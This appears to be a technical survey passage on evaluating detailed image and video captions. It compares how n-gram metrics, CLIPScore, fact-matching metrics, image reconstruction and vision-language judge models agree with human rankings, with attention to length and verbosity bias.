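An example from Kasai and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a score difference. In a photograph, spray from a broken fire hydrant forms a rainbow. The human caption mentions the rainbow and has a CIDEr score of 120.5. A machine caption that leaves it out, "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street", scores 139.2. The human caption is more specific but also five words longer, so the length penalty may have lowered its score too. A second machine caption, identical to the first except that it has "spraying" instead of "spewing", scores 205.2, a 66-point difference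 that neither length nor detail explains.

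## Ranking systems that write detailed captions

COCO captions vary so little in length that a metric's bias toward longer or shorter text has little effect. Detailed captions vary much more. Among the systems that Cheng and colleagues tested for CapArena, average length ranged from 74 words (LLaVA-1.5-7B) to 417 (Gemini 2.0 Flash). References also vary, from one short sentence in some datasets to more than 200 words in others. N-gram scores depend on a candidate's length relative to its reference, so the same metric can rank wordy systems higher on one test set and brief ones higher on another.

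### Human verdicts on long captions

CapArena takes its images from DOCCI, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. Each photograph has one human description, and *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives their average length as 122 words. Fourteen vision-language models described the images in response to prompts such as "Describe this image in detail". Five were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nine were open. The human descriptions were a fifteenth entry in the comparison.

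Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to grade single captions from 1 to 5. Most captions covered the main content of the picture, and the annotators often disagreed about the grade. The researchers therefore switched to pairs, in which an annotator sees an image with two anonymous captions and either picks the better one or declares a tie. They converted the 6,522 verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength s such that

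P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Under the guidelines, annotators had to value precision and informativeness and penalise invented objects heavily. They were not to favour a caption for its length alone, had to rate a shorter caption at least as highly as a longer one with the same information, and had to mark down verbose or redundant text. Their verdicts should therefore be less biased towards long text than people's everyday preferences are.

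GPT-4o did at least as well as the human writers, while most open models ranked well below them. The annotators were graduate students in language processing, four of them authors of the study. On 400 pairs that two people judged, they gave the same verdict 68.3% of the time. (The paper also reports 78.2%, probably for the same pairs without ties.)

To test a metric, the researchers replaced every human verdict with one based on the metric's scores and recomputed the ranking. The caption with the higher score won, unless the scores were close enough to count as a tie. The researchers set the threshold so that ties were about as common as in the human verdicts. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so readers can use the reported values of Kendall's τ to calculate how many pairs each metric put in the wrong order.

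| Metric | Same verdict as people | Spearman correlation of rankings | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length (longer wins) | 0.585 | 0.710 | 19 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 | 19 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 | 31 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 | 35 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 | 55 |
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 | 66 |
| VDC-Score | 0.557 | 0.890 | 12 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with references | 0.627 | 0.943 | 7 |

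Ties push the chance level in the first column below one half. If ties make up a share t of both sets of verdicts, random verdicts match with probability

t² + (1 − t)² / 2

Guessing would give an agreement of 0.415 if 10% of verdicts are ties and 0.384 if 15% are; the latter equals CIDEr's agreement. Guessing never gives less than one third, so CLIPScore's agreement of 0.325 is slightly worse than guessing whatever the share of ties.

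For systems far apart in the human ranking, where the choice was easiest, CLIPScore also agreed with people on just 26.6% of pairs, compared with 35.5% for systems close together. Random errors would not produce this pattern, so CLIPScore must have fairly consistently given higher scores to weaker systems' captions.

The system-level figures are less certain. With 14 systems, a Spearman correlation must be above about 0.54 or below about -0.54 to be significant at the 5% level. CLIPScore's negative correlation barely meets this threshold. The correlations for CIDEr, SPICE and BLEU-4 are compatible with no relation. The data therefore show that CIDEr's ranking is useless here, but not that it ranks detailed captioners in reverse order.

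### Right on pairs, wrong on rankings

VDC-Score turns the reference caption into questions with answers and has a language model check them against the candidate. METEOR matched human judgments on slightly more pairs of captions than VDC-Score, but it put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, compared with 12 for VDC-Score. The number of errors on caption pairs cannot explain this difference, so METEOR's errors must favour some systems more consistently than VDC-Score's do.

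Cheng and colleagues compared each system's win rate under a metric with its win rate under human judgment. The average gap was 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o as judge. If the systems' true win rates were evenly spaced from 20% to 80%, neighbours would be 4.6 points apart. An error of 8.2 points could then move a system past one neighbour and most of the way to the next, while an error of 4.4 points would move it almost level with the first.

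Each system took part in roughly 870 comparisons. If a metric disagreed with people on 40% of them but favoured neither side, the disagreements would shift a system's win rate by only about two points. Even GPT-4o's errors are larger than chance would produce. Cheng and colleagues attribute its disagreements mostly to random preferences on individual captions. That seems a little generous, although GPT-4o is clearly less biased than METEOR.

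METEOR's errors probably depend on caption length. METEOR weights recall much more heavily than precision, and a candidate needs many words to reach high recall against a 122-word reference. Under the original formula, a 115-word caption in which 40% of the words match the reference has an Fmean of 0.38. A 170-word caption scores higher, at 0.40, even though only 30% of its words match, because it has 51 matching words instead of 46.

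Consistent with this account, METEOR and the rule "longer wins" agree with people about equally often on caption pairs, and both misorder 19 pairs of systems. Length is also a misleading guide to some of these systems. On the automatic leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues built later, GPT-4o comes second with an average of 116 words, while LLaVA-1.6-34B comes third from last with 125. However, the study does not report how closely METEOR's bias follows length, system by system. METEOR's Spearman correlation also rose to 0.859 when it was used as an ordinary benchmark score on DOCCI instead of to pick the winners of CapArena's pairs, so part of the misranking depends on the procedure.

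CIDEr's failure may have a different explanation. If the scores come from CIDEr-D, its length penalty removes nearly all of the score when a caption is at least 20 words longer or shorter than its reference, which is common when references average 122 words. The caption closer in length to the reference then tends to score higher, largely regardless of quality.

Every method has difficulty ranking two systems of similar overall strength. For these systems, METEOR agreed with people on 53.0% of pairs, GPT-4o given references on 56.0%, and a second person on 62.0%. GPT-4o's lead over METEOR was wider when the systems were far apart in strength, at 73.3% against 65.7%. Someone comparing two versions of one system would therefore gain less from switching from METEOR to GPT-4o than the overall figures suggest.

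### When the references are short

METEOR can also be biased in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues built the UCM-preference dataset from aerial images whose human captions are brief. For each image, they drew three captions at random from the output of six models. Some of these models were fine-tuned, or trained further, on human captions of aerial images, while the others were zero-shot, without such training. Remote sensing researchers then ranked the three captions without knowing which models had written them.

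Every reference-based metric correlated negatively with the experts' rankings. Multiplied by 100, Kendall's τ_b, which adjusts for ties, was −43.6 for CIDEr, −32.2 for BLEU-1, −31.3 for ROUGE, −21.7 for METEOR, −16.3 for BLEU-4 and −12.4 for SPICE. It was 25.8 for CLIPScore.

The experts preferred zero-shot models to fine-tuned ones in 291 of 346 cases (84%). Zero-shot models tend to write long, detailed descriptions, whereas fine-tuned models learn to write short ones in the annotators' style. Even METEOR penalises long captions when the references are brief. A metric that always scored the fine-tuned model's caption higher would agree with the experts in only 16% of these cases, giving a τ of −68. The negative correlations therefore reflect the metrics' bias towards short captions that resemble the references.

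So METEOR probably overrates wordy systems when the references have 122 words and underrates them when the references are a sentence long.

A second experiment by the same researchers removes most of the difference in style by using one zero-shot model to write ten captions for each image in another aerial dataset. Experts then chose the best from the captions that each of three metrics scored highest. Their choice matched METEOR's top caption 29.3% of the time and CLIPScore's 44.8%. The percentages imply 58 images, or 17 and 26 matches. Random selection would match the experts in at least a third of cases, so METEOR did no better than chance, but it was not clearly worse either. This suggests that the contrast between fine-tuned and zero-shot models caused much of METEOR's negative correlation on UCM-preference.

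The experts' criteria also favoured detail. The experts were asked to consider whether objects were complete and correct, how rich the attributes were, and whether spatial relations were accurate, but not whether the caption was brief. Readers who wanted a quick summary of an aerial image might have chosen the short captions more often, so the 84% applies to readers who want thorough descriptions.

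### Detail, accuracy and fluency rated separately

LongCap-Arena, the benchmark introduced in *VELA*, has separate ratings for descriptiveness, relevance (whether the caption is correct) and fluency. With a single quality rating, researchers couldn't tell whether a metric noticed added detail or merely missed errors. The benchmark has 7,805 images, each with long human references and one machine-written caption. The machine-written captions come from ten models, ranging from GPT-4o to older captioners such as BLIP-2 and GIT. They average 101 words according to the paper, but its totals imply about 73. At least three crowdworkers rated each caption from 1 to 5, and 1,020 people took part in total.

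The table gives τ_c, another version of Kendall's τ for data with ties, multiplied by 100. Each cell shows the results for the benchmark's two test sets.

| Metric | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 28.6 / 32.0 | 2.4 / −10.1 | 25.5 / −3.5 |
| CIDEr | −7.0 / 4.0 | 6.7 / −3.4 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
| CLIPScore, long text cut off | 24.5 / 27.3 | 18.6 / 22.5 | 25.5 / 24.5 |
| CLIPScore, averaged over sentences | −8.6 / 12.8 | 11.5 / 27.5 | 3.2 / 28.4 |
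| GPT-4o with references | 47.0 / 46.9 | 26.2 / 30.4 | 35.4 / 25.1 |
| VELA | 56.4 / 54.0 | 40.0 / 52.3 | 57.4 / 39.0 |
| Individual people | 56.1 / 48.9 | 46.6 / 52.6 | 24.5 / 24.4 |

The two test sets contain only 206 captions in total, so correlations within about 13 points of zero could easily be due to chance. This applies to all of CIDEr's correlations and to BLEU's with relevance.

BLEU tracks how descriptive captions are but not how correct they are. Its brevity penalty offers a simple explanation, because it depends on a caption's length and not on whether the details are true. Against a reference of 131 words, the average the paper reports, a 40-word caption keeps 10% of its score and a 100-word caption keeps 73%. BLEU therefore favours longer captions, which usually contain more detail, until they reach the length of the reference.

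VELA is a metric trained on ratings from the same benchmark. It uses a small language model to compare the candidate with the references, and a version of CLIP that accepts longer text to compare the candidate with the image. It then predicts all three ratings. The paper describes VELA's performance as superhuman because it matched the average rating better than individual people did on descriptiveness and fluency. This advantage is modest, since the human figures came from three people per test set, whereas VELA had learned from thousands of examples how the crowd typically rates.

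The fluency ratings here take redundancy into account, so padding should lower them. In one published example, a caption repeats that "The stadium is used for football matches". The crowdworkers and VELA both gave it 0.5 out of 1 for fluency, while GPT-4o gave it full marks. But individual raters agreed only weakly with the average fluency rating, so these ratings are a rather noisy test of how metrics treat verbosity.

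### How much of the disagreement is about length?

If better systems also write longer descriptions, a length bias can raise a metric's agreement with human judgments, as it did for SPURTS on the Wikipedia descriptions. The best check for this is a dataset in which the longer description is not usually the better one.

Ananthram and colleagues provide such a dataset in DOCENT, which covers paintings, sketches and sculptures from the US National Gallery of Art. The gallery's expert descriptions, written for people who cannot see the works, average 251 words. Art history students compared descriptions by four models for 100 works and made 600 sets of judgements on mistakes, omissions and overall quality. The table shows how well the difference between a metric's scores for two descriptions matched the students' judgements. Positive values mean the metric tended to favour the better description.

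| Metric | Fewer mistakes | Fewer omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | −0.270 | −0.002 | −0.160 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.070 | 0.118 | 0.051 |
| METEOR | −0.103 | 0.260 | 0.113 |
| CIDEr | −0.118 | −0.009 | −0.106 |
| SPICE | 0.308 | 0.464 | 0.458 |
| CLIPScore | 0.145 | 0.176 | 0.181 |

Longer descriptions had more mistakes here and omitted no less, so METEOR agrees only weakly with people. It still does better than length alone, mainly because it gives higher scores to descriptions that cover more of the reference. But it does not detect mistakes, and on CapArena it very likely benefited from the link between length and quality.

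SPICE is by far the best of the older metrics on DOCENT, although it did poorly on CapArena. The students' task may have favored it, since they saw the expert description and judged overall quality by which candidate could best replace it. That is close to what a reference-based metric measures. There were also only four models, so the way one of them writes could account for much of the relation between length and mistakes.

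CapArena's rule against overlong text pushed the human verdicts away from longer captions, which makes METEOR look more biased than it would if it were compared with spontaneous preferences. Even so, always choosing the longer caption matched the human verdict on 58.5% of pairs. Either the longer captions were more informative, or the annotators liked length in spite of the rule. Kapur and colleagues found that their participants preferred added content to padding of the same length, which gives some reason to favour the first explanation, but CapArena's verdicts alone are not enough to decide between the two.

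Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same guidelines as the annotators, leaving out the rule on length. It still agreed with the annotators better than any other method in the study, so the rule probably changed few verdicts. However, a judge with the full guidelines might have agreed even more closely.

Single references are another source of error. CapArena has one human description per image, so an n-gram metric gives no credit for a true detail that the writer left out, and it can misrank systems even if it has no length bias. *GroundCap* (2025), which introduces a dataset of captions linked to objects in the image, omits CIDEr and SPICE because they need several references or a large collection of text to be meaningful. Flawed references affect newer metrics too. Of 25 serious errors by VELA, the researchers traced 12 to references that weren't detailed or accurate enough.

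Small human studies add further uncertainty. In *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026), three experts compared long video captions from five systems. METEOR agreed with them on 55.7% of 122 pairs without ties and CIDEr on 47.5%. METEOR did better, as on CapArena, but both figures are compatible with chance. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had experienced annotators rate 500 detailed captions, but the published text gives the number of annotators only as a placeholder, "X".

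### Why CLIPScore changes sign

CLIPScore correlated negatively with human judgment on CapArena and positively on UCM-preference. Results from the other datasets suggest that CapArena is the exception.

| Dataset | What the figure measures | METEOR | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapArena | Ranking of 14 systems (Spearman) | 0.79 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| Ye and colleagues | Ratings of 500 captions (Pearson) | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
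| LongCap-Arena | Descriptiveness, two test sets (Kendall) | – | −0.07 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| DOCENT | Pairs of descriptions (Spearman) | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| UCM-preference | Ranked captions (Kendall) | −0.22 | −0.44 | 0.26 |

The sizes of these correlations are not comparable, because they use different coefficients and a ranking of systems averages out much of the noise in single captions. Their signs are easier to compare. CIDEr's correlations are near zero or negative throughout, while CLIPScore's are positive everywhere except on CapArena.

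CLIP's limit of 77 tokens accounts for part of the contrast. On UCM-preference, many choices are between a short caption and a long one. CLIP can process only about the first 60 words of the long caption, but those words probably name more of what is visible than the whole short caption does, which tends to raise the long caption's CLIPScore. On CapArena, all 14 systems average more than 60 words, so CLIPScore compares only the openings of the captions and misses much of the later detail that decides the human verdict. *SPECS* reports a similar limit: CLIPScore agrees reasonably well with people on captions under 60 tokens and less well on longer ones.

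However, truncation should make CLIPScore uninformative rather than push it below chance, and it also applies to DOCENT, where CLIPScore's correlation is positive. A variant built on Long-CLIP, which accepts longer text, had a Spearman correlation of −0.226 on CapArena. This is less negative than CLIPScore's −0.574 and not distinguishable from zero, but Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that longer input makes the ranking good.

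How a program handles long text can also matter. In the LongCap-Arena results, scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores removes the input length limit, but it lowers CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings of descriptiveness from 24.5 to −8.6 on one test set and from 27.3 to 12.8 on the other. Because adding sentences does not by itself raise the average, some of CLIPScore's usual agreement with people on detail seems to come from longer captions filling more of its input.

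Another possibility is that weaker systems open with plain summaries, which resemble the captions CLIP learned from, while stronger systems go into detail sooner. Xu and colleagues found that CLIP scored long, informative narratives below ordinary COCO captions, which fits this idea. One could test it by showing people only the first 60 words of each CapArena caption and asking them to choose again. Truncation explains why CLIPScore is weak on CapArena, but without such a test the negative sign remains unexplained.

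## Metrics meant to replace them

Newer metrics are designed not to depend on shared phrases. Some compare the facts in two captions, one generates an image from the caption, and others use a judge model. Each corrects at least one fault of the n-gram metrics, but most have a bias of their own.

### Matching objects, attributes and relations

In *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption* (2024), Dong, Li and colleagues introduced CAPTURE, which adapts the idea behind SPICE to detailed captions. It has four steps:

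1. A parser built on a small language model extracts the objects, attributes and relations from each sentence. The program then reduces words to their base forms and removes duplicates.
2. A list of 317 stop words removes abstract nouns such as "foreground", which name nothing visible.
3. The program matches the remaining elements with those of the reference, first by identical words and then by synonyms. Any element still unmatched gets partial credit between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the closest element on the other side.
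4. Precision and recall give an F1 score for each type of element. The final score weights objects, attributes and relations 5:5:2.

CAPTURE neither rewards nor penalises most padding, because the program removes duplicate facts and much filler contains no element to extract. This makes it fairer to long captions than BLEU or CIDEr-D, but its score does not help identify verbose captions.

True details missing from the references can still lower the score. Without partial credit, each F1 has the same form as SPICE, so adding an element raises the expected score only if its chance of a match exceeds half the current score. *CoRe* (2026) lists scores of about 60 out of 100 for two strong captioners, ShareCaptioner and CogVLM. At that level, a detail needs roughly a 30% chance of appearing in the references to help. Partial credit lowers this threshold, but it also rewards naming a wrong object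 that resembles the right one.

*SC-Captioner* (2025) points out another fault in CAPTURE, which matches attributes without checking which object they belong to. "A red car beside a white house" would get a perfect attribute score against the reference "a white car beside a red house".

The choice of references also affects scores. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the references for the larger of Dong and colleagues' two test sets, which favors captioners that mention the same details as those models. On CapArena, CAPTURE's ranking of systems had a correlation of only 0.61 with the human ranking, lower than METEOR's.

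### Questions drawn from the reference

*AuroraCap* (Chai, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced VDC-Score, which evaluates video descriptions against references that average about 500 words. A language model turns each reference into short question-answer pairs, and the same questions are used for every system. The model then answers them using only the candidate description and checks its answers against those from the reference.

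This procedure does not divide by the candidate's length, so extra words do not lower the score. A generic caption scores poorly because most of the questions cannot be answered from it. True details missing from the reference do not affect the score, whereas under CAPTURE they lower it.

VDC-Score removes the penalty for length, but it also does not penalize false statements, which gives systems a reason to guess. Suppose a caption answers 9 of 20 questions correctly, for a score of 45%. If the captioner adds guesses that address six of the remaining questions, each with a one-in-three chance of being right, the expected score rises to 55%, although on average four of the six new statements are false. An invented object that no question mentions does not affect the score.

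Some answers are also easy to guess. Two language models that never saw the videos scored 20.1% and 23.1% on the detailed descriptions. The best system with access to the videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 43.1%.

### Rebuilding the image

Chen and colleagues avoid references altogether. For their metric, ReconScore, a text-to-image model draws a picture from the caption, and another network, DreamSim, converts the drawing and the original into vectors:

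ReconScore = (cos(original, drawing) + 1) / 2

The idea comes from information theory. The information that a caption shares with an image is

H(image) − H(image | caption)

where H(image) is the uncertainty about the image before one reads the caption and H(image | caption) is what remains afterwards. The first term is the same for every caption of an image, so a better caption is one that leaves less uncertainty. Since nobody can calculate this directly, the distance between the drawing and the original serves as a substitute. The substitution would be exact only with a perfect drawing model, among other assumptions.

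In the remote-sensing test, where the same facts were written in 18, 55 and 168 words, ReconScore was 75.7, 75.8 and 75.0, so length hardly affected it. It was also the only metric in that test to score faithful paraphrases (80.2) above familiar wording with an error (77.5).

The score depends on which model generates the images. Across five such models, the average score for the same captioning method ranged from 71.7 to 80.4. The lowest average came from a model that accepts only 77 tokens, so it has the same problem with long text as CLIPScore.

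A text-to-image model also fills in what the caption omits. If the caption is "a living room" and the model adds a couch and a table, the caption gets credit for furniture it never mentioned. Generic captions of typical scenes could therefore score too high, while details the model draws badly, such as exact counts, would earn too little credit. These are predictions based on how the method works, not measured effects. Chen and colleagues tested only aerial and satellite images, so it is unclear how well ReconScore works on everyday photographs.

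### Judge models that compare two captions

A judge model receives an image and two captions and picks the better one. Cheng and colleagues' automatic benchmark uses GPT-4o as the judge for 600 images. For each image, GPT-4o compares the tested system's caption with one from each of three baseline systems, using a human description as a guide. Each win adds a point and each loss subtracts one, so totals range from −1,800 to 1,800.

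The human description helps only a little. Without it, GPT-4o put nine pairs of CapArena systems in the wrong order instead of seven.

Judge models have no formula that shows how they treat length, so researchers have to measure it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 7,756 pairs of answers to prompts about images, including requests for captions. They defined length bias as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when people preferred the shorter one. They calculated informativeness bias in the same way, but compared answers by how much explanation, context or detail they gave instead of by length. The table shows both biases in percentage points, and its last column shows length bias with BIRCH, the remedy they propose.

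| Judge | Length bias | Informativeness bias | Length bias with BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.9 | 59.0 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2 Vision 90B | 26.7 | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 25.8 | 47.1 | 20.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 19.3 | 29.5 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9 | 40.6 | 9.2 |

A gap in accuracy does not prove that a judge is biased toward long answers, because the pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder. But difficulty cannot explain the informativeness bias. When the less informative answer was better, GPT-4o chose it only 26.3% of the time, well below chance.

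To separate informativeness bias from length bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer, without adding information, until the two answers were within five words of each other in length. GPT-4o's informativeness bias as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6. About a quarter of the bias disappeared with the difference in length, and the rest came from the answers' content.

These judges mostly valued information without checking it against the picture. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. Valuing information would be reasonable if the judge checked it, but a judge that doesn't use the image cannot distinguish correct details from invented ones, so it tends to favour the caption with more details, whether or not they are correct.

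Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested verbosity more directly by pairing a response with a wordier version that had the same meaning. The five vision-language judges they tried were biased more by verbosity than by the order of the responses, and some strongly favoured the wordier version.

### Do references and prompts help?

Zou and colleagues first had the judge write its own answer and use it as a reference. This cut GPT-4o's length bias from 32.9 to 16.9 but lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%, because the model began to reject correct details that were missing from its own answer.

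BIRCH avoids this by having the judge correct both candidates against the image and merge them into one reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%, but a length bias of 20.3 remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash already had little length bias, and BIRCH changed it by less than a point. The method takes about twice as long as ordinary judging.

There is less evidence on the effect of prompts. Lee and colleagues found that asking the judge to inspect the question, image and response in turn raised one model's reliability score from 0.660 to 0.726. That score covers faults such as ignoring a missing image, not verbosity, so the result does not show that better instructions would reduce length bias.

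Studies of text-only judges disagree about whether length bias persists. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested, but warns that it used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions and found that three judges preferred the longer version (0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o had almost no preference (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). GPT-4o has the largest length bias in the table for vision-language judges, so either results from text-only tests do not carry over to vision-language tasks, or the two measures capture different things. Anyone who relies on a judge should test that model on captions.

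A biased judge can still rank systems correctly if the bias affects them all equally. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that judges preferred the longer of two equally good spoken responses, yet their rankings of systems correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. The bias did not favour particular systems there, but detailed captioners differ much more in length, so the same bias could easily change their order.

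Judges may also favour captions from particular models. In an example from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own captions 0.80 on average, while GPT-4o scored them 0.69. Correcting for length would not remove this sort of preference.

### Scoring at equal length

Length-controlled scoring leaves the judge as it is and adjusts the results. It adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

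P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b·d))

As before, s is a system's strength. The new terms are d, how much longer A's caption is, and b, the effect of length on the verdict. A regression estimates s and b from the judge's verdicts. Setting d to zero then gives the expected win rate if the captions were equally long.

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 1,000 images, and A usually writes more:

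| A's caption compared with B's | Images | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer | 500 | 73% |
| 50 words longer | 300 | 65% |
| Same length | 200 | 55% |

A wins 67% of the comparisons overall. With d measured in units of 50 words, the regression gives s_A − s_B = 0.2 and b = 0.4. At equal length, A's win rate is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or 55%, so most of A's lead was associated with length.

The regression can establish only an association between caption length and the judge's verdicts. If A's longer captions won because they contained more correct details, the adjustment removes credit that A deserved. Human verdicts on some of the same pairs would help. If people also favoured the longer captions, with b = 0.3, only the remaining 0.1 would be specific to the judge, and removing just that part would give A a win rate of 64% instead of 55%.

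The method also needs pairs of similar length. If one system always writes 70 words and the other 400, the regression has to estimate a result for captions that neither system wrote.

### Counting correct facts

A checklist seems to avoid these difficulties. Annotators list the facts in an image, and a caption earns credit for each one it includes. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning* (2024) uses this approach in its benchmark, CompreCap. The score is weighted 25% on coverage of objects, 35% on their attributes and 40% on the relations between them.

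Coverage depends heavily on how much a system is asked to write. *CoRe* reports that the model Florence-2-base scored 27.7 on CompreCap when prompted for a caption and 46.5 when prompted for a detailed caption. Its coverage of objects rose from 39% to 70%. The detailed captions may well be more useful, but the gain comes from the prompt, not from a better ability to recognise what is in the picture.

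If a checklist only counts correct facts, no extra sentence can lower the score, so a system should keep writing as long as there is any chance of another match. Subtracting λ points for each false statement changes this. A statement with probability q of being a correct new fact then raises the expected score only if

q > λ(1 − q), or q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the system should add a statement only if it is more likely true than false, while with λ = 0.5, a one-in-three chance of being true is enough. The penalty must apply to everything false in the caption, not just to errors about listed facts. Otherwise, the metric will not penalize invented objects.

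Some metrics penalize invented objects too weakly. *RICO* (2025) uses a score that subtracts CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, from Cover, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. A caption that names six of ten annotated objects and one invented object scores 60 − 14, or 46. A longer caption that names eight annotated objects and four invented ones scores 80 − 33, or 47, even though it adds three invented objects and only two real ones.

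Penalties for false statements don't discourage repetition, since a repeated fact is still true. A metric can penalize repetition by counting each correct fact once and dividing by the total number of statements, including repeats. A caption with a single safe statement still scores 100%, so this form of precision has to be read alongside coverage. DCScore, by Ye and colleagues, makes such a count possible by breaking captions into small units of information and assessing each one.

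Another option is to give every system the same word limit, such as 100 words, so that filler takes up space that facts could have used. Asking systems to write within the limit is fairer than cutting their captions off, because cutting favours systems that put their facts first. The best limit depends on the reader, so results at 50, 100 and 200 words would be more informative than a single total. The limit also has to be strict, unlike PAGER's loose one.

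### When the old metrics are still informative

Speed is the simplest reason to keep the older metrics. According to *VELA*, BLEU takes 0.46 milliseconds per caption, CIDEr 1.3 and GPT-4o about 1,900. Scoring 5,000 captions one after another would therefore take 2 seconds with BLEU, 7 seconds with CIDEr and 2.6 hours with GPT-4o. ReconScore, at 28 seconds per image, would need almost 39 hours. A developer who checks a model many times during training can run BLEU or CIDEr every time.

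The older metrics are also reproducible. The same captions, references and code will give the same BLEU score in ten years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model used as a judge. Most published results use the older metrics, so these are often the only way to compare a new system with an old one.

Metrics such as CIDEr remain useful when the candidates are short and written in the style of the references, each image has several references, and the systems write captions of similar length. A large fall in CIDEr between two versions of a COCO captioner is a good reason to look for a fault, but a small rise is weak evidence of improvement, especially if developers trained the system on CIDEr.

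Comparisons between systems with different styles are much less informative. Chai and colleagues list a CIDEr score of 55.3 for GPT-4V on the short captions of Flickr30k, below the 74.9 of the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, and remark that GPT-4V's results seem oddly low. The gap is more likely due to a difference in style than to worse recognition of the pictures. On Chai and colleagues' own long video descriptions, CIDEr and BLEU were close to zero for several types of caption, so there was almost no difference in scores to compare.

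### What to report with a score

A careful report of captioning results would include:

- the average length and spread of each system's captions and of the references, along with the prompts and any length limits;
- the exact version of each metric, such as CIDEr-D or CLIPScore with long text cut off, and the number and origin of the references;
- accuracy and coverage as separate figures, so that readers can see whether a longer caption gained facts or errors;
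- for a judge, the model version, the full prompt, results with the captions in both orders, and win rates before and after adjusting for length;
- confidence intervals, and a note of any metric that developers used as a training reward.

Two simple checks would make these figures easier to interpret. The first is to rank the systems with a baseline that always prefers the longer caption. If its ranking is nearly the same as the metric's, the metric may be measuring little besides length. The second is to add empty phrases to a sample of the captions and score them again. Any rise in score is due to verbosity, and researchers can compare it directly with the gap between the systems. For visual question answering, the equivalent check is to rewrite correct short answers as full sentences and count how many are no longer marked correct.
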